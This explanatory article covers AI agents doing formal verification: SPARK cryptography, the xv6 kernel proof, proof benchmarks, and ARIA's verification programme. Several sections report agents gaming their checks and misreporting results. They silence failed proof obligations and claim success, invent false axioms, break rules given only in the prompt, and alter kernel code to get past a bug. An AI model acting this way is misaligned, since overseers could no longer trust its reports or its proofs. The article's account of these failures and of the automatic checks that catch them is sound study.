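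Philipp estimates that human supervision took a twentieth to a fortieth of the effort that comparable verification by hand would take. But some defects passed every proof, and the agent tried to get around the checks where they were weak.

### Write, prove, repair, test

For the copying function with the 64-cell buffer, the loop begins when the agent writes the function and its contract. A contract consists of preconditions, which must hold when the function starts, and postconditions, which the function guarantees when it finishes.

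GNATprove then generates a proof obligation for every operation that could fail. One obligation is to show that the function writes only to cells 1 to 64. GNATprove cannot prove this because a name might have 80 characters, so it reports the line.

The agent reads the report and repairs the code. It can make the function reject long names or add a precondition that the name has at most 64 characters. The precondition moves the problem to the callers, because GNATprove then has to prove at every call that the name is short enough. The agent repeats these steps until no obligation fails.

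Testing comes last. Known-answer tests compare the program's results with published correct ones. Interoperability tests connect the program to other people's software, here OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, and strongSwan, which sets up private networks.

A failed proof doesn't always mean the code is wrong. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from the company that develops the SPARK tools, warns that automatic provers sometimes fail on true claims, especially about division and floating-point numbers. But a failure can also reveal an old bug. AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes how product manager Tony Aiello had an agent translate part of a drone control system from C++. Some proofs failed because the original code could calculate a negative width for the strip of ground a sensor covered, and the agent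 had copied this mistake without detecting it.

### What the proofs cover

The number of obligations shows how much code GNATprove checked, but not how strong the guarantees are. AdaCore distinguishes five levels:

| Level | What it establishes | Where AdaCore recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | the code obeys SPARK's restrictions | as a first step |
| Bronze | the program never reads data that has no value yet | as much of the code as possible |
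| Silver | no run-time errors, such as buffer overflows | critical software, by default |
| Gold | selected safety or security properties | the parts that need those properties |
| Platinum | the code does everything its requirements demand | the most critical parts only |

Philipp's agents proved full correctness for a few cryptographic functions. For the rest, they proved only the absence of run-time errors, which is SPARK's Silver level. That still prevents an attacker from using a buffer overflow to take control of the program. Silver does not cover running out of memory, so it would not have ruled out the crash that a malicious archive could cause in lean-zip.

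The next level of proof can be much harder. In AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026), an agent took about four hours to prove that the code estimating a simulated rover's position had no run-time errors. The proof assumed that the estimate stayed within certain limits each time the code ran. Aiello then wanted to prove that the estimate would stay within those limits over repeated runs. The agent could write suitable properties, but Aiello had to abandon every approach to proving them, in one case because a fuzzer showed that a key claim was false.

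No proof in Philipp's study shows that a protocol is secure. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and the rules can be flawed. A draft of TLS 1.3, for example, had a flaw that let an attacker impersonate a client, so even a perfect implementation of that draft would have been vulnerable. As a next step, Philipp suggests adding Tamarin, a tool for analyzing protocols, to the agents' loop.

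### Two SSH fields in the wrong order

One of the defects that passed every proof was in the agents' code for SSH, the protocol that OpenSSH uses. Two computers that connect over SSH first agree on a shared secret, K. They also calculate H, a hash of the messages they have exchanged. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Protocol*, define each encryption key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

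The sign ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. X is a letter from A to F that gives each key a different value, and session_id is the value of H from the first exchange on that connection.

The agents' code joined two of these fields in the wrong order. If they were the letter and the session identifier, the joined text would have the same length and fit in the same buffer, and the hash function would accept it, but the resulting key would differ from the one the standard requires. GNATprove had to show only that nothing overflowed or crashed, which was true.

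The first stage of a connection might not reveal the mistake either. The server proves its identity by signing H, and the client checks that signature before either side uses the new keys, so the check would succeed. The connection would fail only when one computer tried to read the other's first encrypted message. If both computers ran the agents' software, they would make the same mistake and communicate normally, but a test against OpenSSH would expose it.

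Even that test can be too short to catch a swap of H and the session identifier, because the two are identical in the first exchange. The error would appear only when the computers renewed their keys, which the standard recommends after every gigabyte or every hour.

### An encoder for one size out of three

The other defect was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers. One step spreads the bits of a secret number over a grid of 64 entries. Longa (2026), in *FrodoKEM*, a draft standard, specifies three sizes:

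| Version | Bits in each entry | Bits in the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM-640 | 2 | 128 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 3 | 192 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 4 | 256 |

The agents' encoder was correct for only one of the sizes. For example, an encoder that always put two bits in each entry would work for FrodoKEM-640, but for FrodoKEM-976 it would encode 128 bits of the secret and leave out the other 64. It would still write only to the 64 entries, and every value would be in the permitted range, so a proof that the code had no run-time errors would succeed.

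A stronger proof would not necessarily help. Philipp traces the defect to a specification that did not match the standard. If the specification also calls for two bits in every entry, GNATprove can prove that the code meets it. Known-answer tests would catch the mistake, but only if they covered more than one size.

Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications along with the usual prose and test results. An agent would then not have to translate the standard, and either defect would show up as a failed proof obligation. This seems right for both cases, though a mistake in the official specification would spread to everyone who used it.

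### Obligations that the agent silenced

SPARK lets programmers mark a failed check as justified, because some warnings are false alarms. An agent can use the same feature to hide a check that it cannot prove. In Philipp's project, the agent silenced checks this way and reported success, and people had to catch it. Aiello's agent failed to prove almost anything about the drone code, then similarly filled the program with annotations to excuse the failures.

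*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this behavior. In that study, an agent rebuilt the proofs for curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used by the messaging app Signal. Over 24 runs, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of what was required. A manual audit then found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had invented, all but one of them false for some inputs. Another five proofs worked locally but broke proofs in other parts of the library.

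The researchers told the agent not to change the specification, add axioms or break other parts of the library. A program enforced the first rule, and the agent followed it in all 451 rounds of work. The other two rules appeared only in the prompt, and the agent broke both. The false proofs that the researchers could trace came from long sessions in which the agent had accumulated a lot of earlier work. Lack of ability was not the main cause, since the same model, started afresh, proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

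Sun and colleagues now use eight automatic checks and ignore the agent's reports of success. One check rejects new axioms, another repeats the proofs for every file the agent edited, and a third stops it from copying the original proof from the project's history. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a similar defense for another set of proof tasks. One program confirms that the agent has not altered the task, and another looks for statements that the proof assumes without proving. Such checks need little human time, but each blocks only a trick that somebody has anticipated. Philipp concludes that agents can be trusted to establish only as much as their feedback can test.

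### Who checks the specification?

Agents can write proofs faster than people can read specifications. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that used existing fuzzing programs as specifications for 123 libraries, produced machine-checked proofs and uncovered hundreds of bugs. But a fuzzing program may call a library's functions in only one order, so the proof doesn't cover programs that call them differently. Lim and colleagues expect such gaps to become the main risk as proofs become easier to produce.

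Better models will not necessarily close the gap between what the tools accept and what the user asked for. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compared three models and found that the more capable ones wrote more specifications that the tools accepted, but that the share matching the user's request did not rise in proportion.

One remedy is to have AI check the specification too. A model given the request "sort this list" and then a formal specification tends to interpret the specification as describing sorting. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two models. The first translates the specification into plain English without access to the original request, and the second compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first item of a list, but the translation described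 removing the last.

On contracts for short textbook programs, this method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected 8.3% of the correct contracts. If it did as well on 1,000 contracts from a real project, 50 of them wrong, it would flag about 126, including 47 of the wrong ones, and miss three. That would save reviewers a lot of reading, but the three it missed could be enough for an attacker. Cryptographic contracts are also harder to read than textbook ones. With the strongest judge model Amster and colleagues tested, the two-step method was no longer clearly better than asking that model directly with the same guidance.

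Another remedy is to test the specification before proving anything. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) turns specifications into programs that can run on sample inputs, so an agent can check whether they accept the right answers. Samples from all three FrodoKEM sizes would probably have revealed the error in the encoder's specification.

Mistakes of this kind also occur in well-known verified libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries advertised as verified. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of these caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant, were in the specifications and proofs.

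Tests, in turn, can miss errors that proof catches. Apple, quoted by 9to5Mac, says an early version of its code for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, was missing a step. The error mattered only in rare cases, and Apple says conventional tests would have missed it. Proof found it because Apple was comparing the code with the published standard. Proofs and tests are therefore most useful together, provided they don't share a mistake.

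In Philipp's project, the tests could have shared the code's errors, because agents wrote many of the tests as well as the code. An agent that misreads a standard may write a test with the same misreading, and nobody separately audited these tests. The main protection against such errors was the software from outside the project. Philipp also suggests having several agents work independently from the same standard and comparing their programs. This would catch some errors, but agents built on similar models may well misread the same sentence in the same way.

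### Six hours or six weeks

The claim that supervision takes 20 to 40 times less effort rests on little evidence. In one comparison, about six hours of supervision matched about six weeks of work by a junior developer. At 40 hours a week, six weeks is 240 hours, or 40 times the supervision time.

The ratio covers only human hours, so it excludes the cost of running the models. It also treats all hours as equal, although supervising these agents takes someone who understands both cryptography and proof. If that person's time cost three times as much as the junior developer's, the saving would fall from 40 times to about 13, which is still large. One comparison is not enough to tell how much the saving varies between tasks, but it would probably be smaller for proving full correctness than for proving the absence of run-time errors.

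AdaCore's experience suggests that the saving grows with practice. Aiello spent a couple of weeks, part-time, helping the agent prove the drone code free of run-time errors. He then turned what he had learned into instructions for agents, and the agent completed the proof on its own using a first draft of them. In another project, AdaCore reports, an agent wrote a memory system for AI tools in SPARK and proved it free of run-time errors in just over a week. AdaCore sells SPARK tools and so has an interest in such results, but it also published the agents' failures.

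The developers of curve25519-dalek needed three people and five months to verify it, while the final run by Sun and colleagues took 11.4 hours and cost $467. However, their agent started with the library's main contracts and a collection of trusted facts, which the developers presumably had to write or assemble during those five months. The $467 also excludes $1,452 for earlier runs, from which the researchers learned what their automatic checks had to catch.

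## The xv6 kernel: verifying an operating system with AI agents

An operating-system kernel is harder for AI agents to verify than compression or encryption code. It may run on several processor cores at once, must respond to devices at any moment, and can lose power halfway through saving a file. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they verified such a kernel in 102 days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

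The kernel is xv6, a small version of Unix. *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system* dates it to the summer of 2006, when MIT needed it for a course. At 6,657 lines of C and assembly, it is a little shorter than seL4 but does more, since it handles files and device drivers itself and runs on eight cores. It was not designed to be verified, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little except to fix bugs.

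The proof is about 1.6 million lines long. Agents wrote 1.27 million of those lines, and other tools generated the rest.

### Typing "echo hello world"

Suppose someone switches on the machine and types "echo hello world", a command to print the last two words on the screen. According to the main theorem, the machine can then print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as running out of memory. The theorem also covers sessions that combine several other commands, such as saving text to a file and searching it.

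The theorem covers every run the hardware model allows. Before the two words can appear, the kernel must start, load the program that reads commands, create a new process, fetch the echo program from disk and operate the console. A bug in any of these steps that could put the wrong words on the screen would make the theorem false.

The theorem also allows for hostile programs. A user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, and that program may print anything, including a fake command prompt, until the machine restarts. But it cannot damage the kernel or change files it was not given, so the guarantee about echo holds again after a restart. A kernel flaw that let the program take over the machine would contradict the theorem, whatever method the attacker used. Chlipala's argument about the service that adds positive numbers applies here to a whole computer.

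The theorem holds whatever order the cores, the disk and the console act in. It also holds if the power fails at any point, even partway through a single instruction. In one example, a user saves a word to a file, the machine restarts, and a search of the file must still find the word.

The theorem is about the exact bytes that the compiler produced, so a compiler bug cannot undermine it. This meant proving that the compiler's shortcuts were correct. For example, xv6 at one point divides by 360, which is 8 × 45. The compiler, GCC, divides by 8 and then multiplies by a huge number M instead of dividing by 45. The product 45 × M leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴, and the processor keeps only the last 64 bits of a result, so multiplying by M undoes a multiplication by 45.

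The same trick works on a toy computer that keeps only the remainder of each result after dividing by 16. To divide 12 by 3, it can multiply 12 by 11 to get 132, which is 8 × 16 + 4, and keep the 4. But 13 × 11 leaves 15, which is the wrong answer for 13 ÷ 3. The trick works only for exact multiples of the divisor, so the proof must show that xv6 never uses it on other numbers.

### How to split the proof

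Suppose a shared counter holds 5, and two cores each read it, add one, and write the result back. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. These six steps can happen in 20 different orders, and only 2 give the right answer, 7. With ten steps on each core there are 184,756 orders, so checking them one by one is hopeless for a whole kernel.

Programmers prevent such errors with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time. Concurrent separation logic, the method in the paper's title, turns this practice into rules about ownership. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A function that takes the lock also takes ownership of the counter, and must give it back when it releases the lock. The function's proof can leave out the other cores, because the rules prevent them from using the counter in the meantime.

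Each function in xv6 has a specification, which lists what the function must own when it starts and what it gives back. The proof of a function relies on the specifications of the functions it calls, but not on their code. Agents can therefore work on many functions at once, and the proof assistant Rocq can check the proofs separately. A final theorem combines all the proofs, starting from the first instruction after the power comes on. If two specifications don't fit together, Rocq rejects the final theorem.

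One such conflict exposed a bug. Ordinary programs and the kernel used separate code to print on the console. The agents proved each piece of code correct, but each proof required its code to have sole ownership of the same hardware, so the two proofs couldn't be combined. The bug was that if both pieces of code printed at the same moment, they could overfill the hardware's queue.

People can read the intermediate specifications less carefully because the final theorem tests them, but they still have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, which take up 4,627 lines, plus 21,212 lines that describe the processor. Together these make up less than 2% of the proof. That is still a lot to check, since the 4,627 lines alone are about two-thirds as long as the kernel.

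### Eleven bugs and a flaw in the hardware model

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in grep, xv6's search program. In one, a processor could run leftover instructions from an earlier program instead of the new program's. In another, two processes that created and deleted files at the same time could leave a disk record unusable until the next restart. The start-up code worked on the emulator that xv6's developers used, but not on hardware that followed the official specification for RISC-V, the processor design that this version of xv6 runs on. Grep silently stopped searching when it reached a very long line.

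Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found a bug in the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors, which their proof assumes is correct. In the model, one core could accidentally restore access to memory after another core had removed it. They noticed the bug because they could not complete a proof about memory, and the model's developers agreed that it was real. An error that made the model's hardware safer than real hardware would have been more dangerous, because they could have completed the proof without noticing it.

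### Two experts and 492 agent sessions

Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework that applies concurrent separation logic to the hardware. They also decided how to divide the kernel into layers and what the main theorems should be. They typed 6,058 prompts, which together contain about three times as much text as their paper. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and many were just requests for the proof of one function. In the long ones, they mostly told the agents which abstraction to use.

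The agents wrote the proofs and helped write the intermediate specifications in 492 recorded sessions, with up to eight running at once. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented several computers.

The agents did well when a function had a clear specification, but were bad at choosing abstractions. They first described the file system in terms of the raw bytes on the disk, and the specifications grew too long for them to handle. They finished the proofs only after the researchers made them work with files and directories instead. Several times an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to its goal, and the researchers threw the work away and started again with more precise instructions. Three of the hardest problems took three attempts each. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame the failed attempts on their own incomplete understanding of the problems,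 which those attempts helped them improve.

Having agents review one another's plans also helped. One agent was stuck on a design for about two days. Two others then exchanged plans with it about ten times in a few hours, and it completed the proofs in about two more hours.

Like the agents in the SPARK project, these sometimes evaded the task. One changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past a bug that it had not recognized. The theorem that files survive a crash also had a flaw that was harder to detect. For a while, it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it guaranteed nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and found out only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. Rocq could not have detected the flaw, because the theorem's proof was valid.

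Less experienced people might not have managed this. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and he and Zeldovich have published work on verified file systems since 2015.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem limits what the machine may print, but a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond, but they have not proved that it always makes progress. The verified kernel is designed to halt when some of its internal tables are full, so an attacker who filled them would stop the machine without contradicting the theorem.

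There is also no proof that one process cannot learn another's secrets. This is probably the most important omission for a computer with several users. The seL4 team did prove such a property for some configurations.

The researchers wrote their own model of the memory, disk and other devices, and tested it along with the processor model. They ran 77 small test programs on an emulator and, where possible, on a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences from the model. Many were harmless, but in one serious case the model's disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected the model and repaired the proof. Tests can miss such differences, and some remain. RISC-V also permits processors that reorder memory operations more freely than the model does, and the theorem does not apply to those.

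### Nine person-years by the formula

The quadratic cost estimate based on seL4 predicts the effort for a kernel of xv6's size:

20 × (6,657 / 10,000)² ≈ 8.9 person-years

Two people working every day for 102 days put in about 0.56 person-years, or roughly a sixteenth of that. The comparison is loose because some differences between the projects raise the ratio and others lower it. The table's seL4 figures for code and proof length come from Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025).

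| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Human effort | 20 person-years | at most 0.56 |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Design of the kernel | made for verification | already existed |
| Code that the proof covers | C | compiled machine code |
| Main property | the code matches a full specification | only permitted output appears on the console |

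xv6 was the harder target in several respects, which makes the saving more impressive. But its researchers could build on proof tools and a processor model that did not exist in 2009, while 9 of seL4's 20 person-years went into general tools. The xv6 figure also leaves out the work of the machines, which ran for more than 2,000 hours. So AI deserves only part of the credit for the factor of sixteen.

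Other experts report large time savings too. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took about 96 hours to write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler. The essay's author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a relatively safe choice for current and emerging tools. If the paper's formula holds for larger programs, verifying 200,000 lines at the xv6 rate would take about 500 person-years, even with the sixteenfold saving.

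The time saved on proof maintenance may matter more for production code. One change to seL4 took about a person-year of proof repair. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof to a new version of xv6 26 times, and the 25 updates they could measure took a median of 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Most of these updates were mechanical, because any edit to the source moves instructions to new addresses. The slowest took 12.2 hours and included a new check in the code, which changed a specification. A redesign of the kernel would presumably take much longer.

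### Larger programs and missing invariants

Benchmarks offer some evidence of how well agents do without two experts guiding them. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, December 2025) tested models on 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, including an operating system, a memory allocator and storage software. For each task, the researchers removed the proof of one function and asked a model to write a new one. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 81% of the tasks. It did about as well on an operating system that was not public when the model was trained, so memorized proofs cannot explain the result.

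The model also completed 23 of 25 proofs that the operating system's developers had left unfinished. Seventeen of these had a partial human proof to start from, and the model finished 16 of them. Without the partial proofs, it finished only 6 of the 17. In another file, it identified five statements that needed correcting, and the developers agreed.

It proved every task from three systems but only 37% of those from a controller for Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. Many of the failed tasks needed an invariant stronger than the property to be proved, and the model could not find it. *KVerus* (2026), another tool for writing Rust proofs, had a similar gap between small and large programs, proving 80% of 313 single-file tasks but only 31% of 166 tasks from CortenMM, a memory-management system.

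Yang and colleagues gave the model a finished design and asked for one proof at a time. *Vero*, published by Ye, Lou and colleagues in August 2026, tested agents on 43 whole programs that the team had translated into Lean from Python and three verification languages. Agents had 90 minutes per program. In one version they wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other they received the code and wrote only the proofs.

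| Model | Programs completed, code and proofs | Programs completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

When GPT-5.5 at its highest effort wrote the code as well as the proofs, it proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. If its failures were independent, it would prove every specification in an average program, which has 63, about once in 5,000 attempts. It did so for 27 of the 43 programs, so its failures must be concentrated in the other 16. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a program typically depended on the same few missing invariants. One good idea about the whole program would therefore help more than further attempts at each proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to supply such an idea for the file system.

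The agents' freedom to write the code also had a drawback. In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that satisfied every specification but ran less efficiently. The lower efficiency may be acceptable in a rarely used tool, but not in a busy server.

Stronger models have appeared since both tests, so current scores are probably higher. But neither test is a good guide to kernels, because Vero leaves out most concurrent software and VeruSAGE skips some of the features that Rust programmers use to verify it. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues that pass-or-fail tests reveal too little about where a model's reasoning breaks down. The more detailed analysis in the Vero and VeruSAGE studies partly answers that objection.

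### Rust code already in Linux

Another way to reach production software is to verify a small, exposed part of a large program. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) started with Binder, which Android apps use to communicate with system services on more than three billion devices. Its Linux kernel driver has to decode data from apps that may be malicious. Developers have rewritten the driver in Rust, which rules out most memory-safety bugs, but a malformed message might still crash the kernel.

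Klaus first asked the driver's maintainer what was worth proving. Existing tools then translated the decoding code from Rust into Lean, and AI provers wrote some of the proofs. The resulting theorem is that the decoder never crashes and returns either a valid object or an error for every possible input.

The tools could not translate one feature, a block of memory that the program can read as several different types. Klaus replaced it with a plain array of 40 bytes and added automatic checks that the layout matches the original. The proof therefore covers a slightly altered copy of the code. It also depends on the translation tools being correct and, unlike the xv6 proof, on the compiler being correct. In return, the proof does not need repair every time someone recompiles the kernel.

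People still do much of the work in this approach. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied it to eight pieces of cryptographic code. An AI prover completed the proofs of two theorems about the limits of a calculation, but people had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants.

Linux contains about 92,000 lines of Rust, or roughly 0.2% of the kernel. When Klaus ran all of it through the first translation step, no language feature caused a failure. Of the 28 components that failed, 27 did so because they call kernel functions that had not been modeled. One shared model of these functions could therefore make it possible to write proofs about most of this code, though someone would still have to decide what to prove about each component. For Binder, the maintainer also wanted proof that the driver cleans up exactly what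 it has set up. That proof depends on the larger half of the driver, which Klaus has not yet translated.

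## ARIA's programme: the case for verifying critical software at scale

In May 2026 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to verify more important software than xv6 or lean-zip, such as operating systems that many people depend on and the programs that guard power companies' networks. ARIA cites HACMS as evidence that the approach works. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, is the first author of the HACMS paper.

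The money is part of a £59 million research program. According to the program's overview page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA originally wanted to provide mathematical guarantees for AI systems that run, for example, energy grids and supply chains. It dropped much of that plan because general-purpose models improved faster than it had expected. It had also assumed that developers might keep dangerous dual-use models from the public, and it now considers that assumption false.

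### Six weeks to build, one week to attack

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out a competition between builders and attackers. The builders, called blue teams, work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks writing a piece of software and proving its main security properties against a stated threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. An independent red team, which has watched the work from the start, then attacks the result for a week. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees on its next target with ARIA. The cycles are short so that ARIA can choose harder targets as AI improves.

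ARIA planned to pay three to six blue teams £2.5–3.5 million each and the red team £2–3 million. It expects each blue team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. The programme runs from September 2026 to the end of November 2027, which allows at most eight cycles. Computing could therefore cost a team up to £1.6 million, about half its budget. By comparison, Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions to verify xv6.

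ARIA's red team has only one week to attack every blue team's system, while the HACMS red team had six weeks at a time. ARIA's team can prepare during the build, and AI tools should make it faster, but a system that survives may still have passed an easier test than the HACMS quadcopter did.

| Target | ARIA's examples | Why ARIA wants to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | network gateways, remote access, software updates | an attack could cost lives, and old equipment is hard to replace |
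| Widely used software | operating systems, browsers, compilers, cryptographic libraries | one flaw can affect a large share of the world's computers |
| Systems that run AI models | separating customers' data, protecting model weights | attackers could steal models or tamper with their answers |
| Proof tools | proof checkers | AI searching for proofs will find any flaw in the checker |

ARIA rejects projects that produce only tools or make vague or inflated claims of assurance. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs but keep ownership of the software. If they take no steps toward using or selling it within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or make them release the code.

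### The first eight projects

ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, after a first deadline of July 1. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's overview gives no results, and few are due yet. If the teams started on time, they finished their first cycle in late October and will finish their second shortly before Christmas.

Eight projects are more than ARIA planned for in its call. Eight blue teams at the minimum of £2.5 million each would use the whole £20 million and leave nothing for the red team, so probably some awards are smaller, the eight include the red team, or ARIA has found more money. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* still lists the call as open on the original terms, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives October 31 as the cut-off for the next batch.

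### Ammann's argument

Nora Ammann, who directs the program, made the case for it in a public letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). The letter asks for applications, so it is advocacy, but it sets out the argument clearly. It rests on four premises:

- Finding and patching bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally.
- Proof removes whole classes of bugs at once.
- AI has made proofs much cheaper.
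- Engineers can put verified parts where they protect many other systems.

Ammann concludes that AI could support an effort on the scale of Y2K, when programmers spent the late 1990s repairing software that stored years as two digits. Ammann also concludes that now is the time to test whether it can.

The claim about patching is the weakest of the four. Ammann argues that attackers and defenders get the same bug-finding models, but defenders also have to test each fix and install it on old equipment. Each patch fixes only one vulnerability, and nobody knows how many are left. But the premise holds mainly for software that is slow to update, such as that in factories and hospitals, and is weak for browsers, which are on ARIA's list.

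### Writing down what old software should do

ARIA argues, much as Chlipala does, that if designers can state everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find."

The strongest objection is that for most existing software, nobody can state what the program should do. That knowledge is spread across old emails, bug reports and the memories of the people who run the software. An AI agent without it may prove that the program does something its users never wanted, as happened with the encoder in Philipp's project. Ammann concedes that getting specifications right for real systems remains "genuinely hard."

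One reply is that security often needs only a small part of a full specification. The rule that a program never writes outside its buffers is the same for every program, and writing a rule that keeps one customer's data from reaching another takes little knowledge of what either customer does. Engineers can write such rules once and reuse them. This reply works less well for a water company that has to specify who may open which valve and when. ARIA plans to have infrastructure operators check specifications of that kind, and its red team will look for attacks that the specification or threat model left out.

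### Where attackers would go instead

Attackers who cannot break a verified program will look for another way in. ARIA limits its claim to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a program. This excludes tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with a supplier's software, and reading secrets from a machine's physical behavior.

ARIA estimates that "pure cyber", the part that perfect software everywhere would eliminate, accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The other 60–70% would remain, and would probably grow as attackers shifted to other methods. ARIA values a full solution at a trillion pounds a year or more, but that figure depends on a rough estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, and no programme of this size could secure all the world's software.

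Even within pure cybersecurity, a verified component does not necessarily protect what is behind it. Suppose a hospital puts a verified gateway in front of an old scanner. The gateway can reject every message in the wrong format, but it will let through a correctly formatted message that triggers a bug in the scanner's software, unless the gateway's specification also describes that bug.

ARIA answers that once proof had closed some routes of attack, defenders could concentrate on the rest. This is reasonable, since attackers currently take the easiest route and would find the next one harder. Many formal-methods researchers make the same modest claim. Some compare proof to a slice of Swiss cheese, because every layer of defense has holes and an attacker gets through only where the holes line up. An organization with verified software would still need monitoring, backups and staff who recognize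 a fraudulent email.

### Twenty thousand lines per team

ARIA's main evidence that proofs have become easier to produce is a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 specifications. General-purpose models had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Today's models would presumably do better, but the benchmark did not test writing the specification, which is the step Ammann calls hard.

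The xv6 proof is better evidence, and it allows a rough estimate of what ARIA's money can buy. A blue team of two to four people working for 15 months puts in 2.5 to 5 person-years. If effort grows with the square of a program's length, as in the estimate based on seL4, and AI gives the same sixteenfold saving as for xv6, then verifying a program of n lines takes

E(n) = (20 / 16) × (n / 10,000)² person-years

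Five person-years would be enough to verify 20,000 lines of code, and two and a half would be enough for about 14,000. If AI became ten times better at verification, these limits would rise to about 63,000 and 45,000 lines, still far below the 40 million lines in Linux.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. Few teams have two people as experienced with kernels as Kaashoek and Zeldovich, but ARIA's teams can spend far more on computing and use stronger models. Splitting the work into separate components would also let a team cover more code. Even if a team could cover ten times as many lines as estimated, it still could not cover a whole browser or operating system.

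This is why the choice of target matters. A program that checks whether a software update is genuine may be only a few thousand lines long, yet an attacker who defeats it can install anything on every machine that relies on it. ARIA asks for components of this kind, and for plans that start with a small, immediately useful target and build toward larger ones. The objection that large programs are out of reach is therefore decisive against verifying everything, but weak against ARIA's plan.

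### Verified software that few people use

Verified software improves security only if people use it. Researchers at Microsoft and the French institute Inria built miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, but it remained mostly a research project while browsers and websites kept their existing libraries. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has avoided whole classes of compiler bugs for well over a decade, but most C programmers still use GCC or Clang, which are free for commercial use and usually produce faster code.

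The armed forces have been slow too. *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that, eight years after HACMS ended, DARPA was still pushing for wider military use of the resilient software tools it had developed.

The reasons for not switching to verified software are mostly ordinary: switching costs money, the new program may lack features that some customers need, and a buyer can't see the attacks that a proof prevented. Repairing proofs used to be another deterrent, but AI has made small repairs easy.

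Verified code is easier to get adopted when it replaces one part of a product without users having to notice. In 2017 Mozilla added verified cryptographic routines to Firefox, which came from the same wider research project as miTLS. Verifying code that is already in use avoids the problem of adoption. Android phones already run the Binder driver, and the messaging app Signal uses curve25519-dalek, so a proof about either can benefit users who have never heard of formal verification. However, code written without proof in mind is harder to verify.

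With this history in mind, ARIA judges applicants partly on whether anyone is likely to use their software, prefers parts that owners can add to existing systems, and may give extra money to teams that are ready to deploy. These measures make adoption more likely, but a water company will also want to know who will maintain the software after the programme ends in 2027.

### Cheaper measures

Owners of vulnerable software can do several things that cost less than a full proof.

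| Measure | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Adding bounds checks to existing code | overflows that corrupt memory, wherever there is a check | crashes when a check fails, and other kinds of mistake |
| Isolating a program | damage outside the isolated area, if the isolation holds | damage to everything inside it |
| Rewriting in a memory-safe language | nearly all memory-safety bugs | crashes, faulty logic, and bugs in unsafe sections or old libraries |
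| Proving the absence of run-time errors | memory-safety bugs, and crashes from errors such as dividing by zero | wrong results, and running out of memory |
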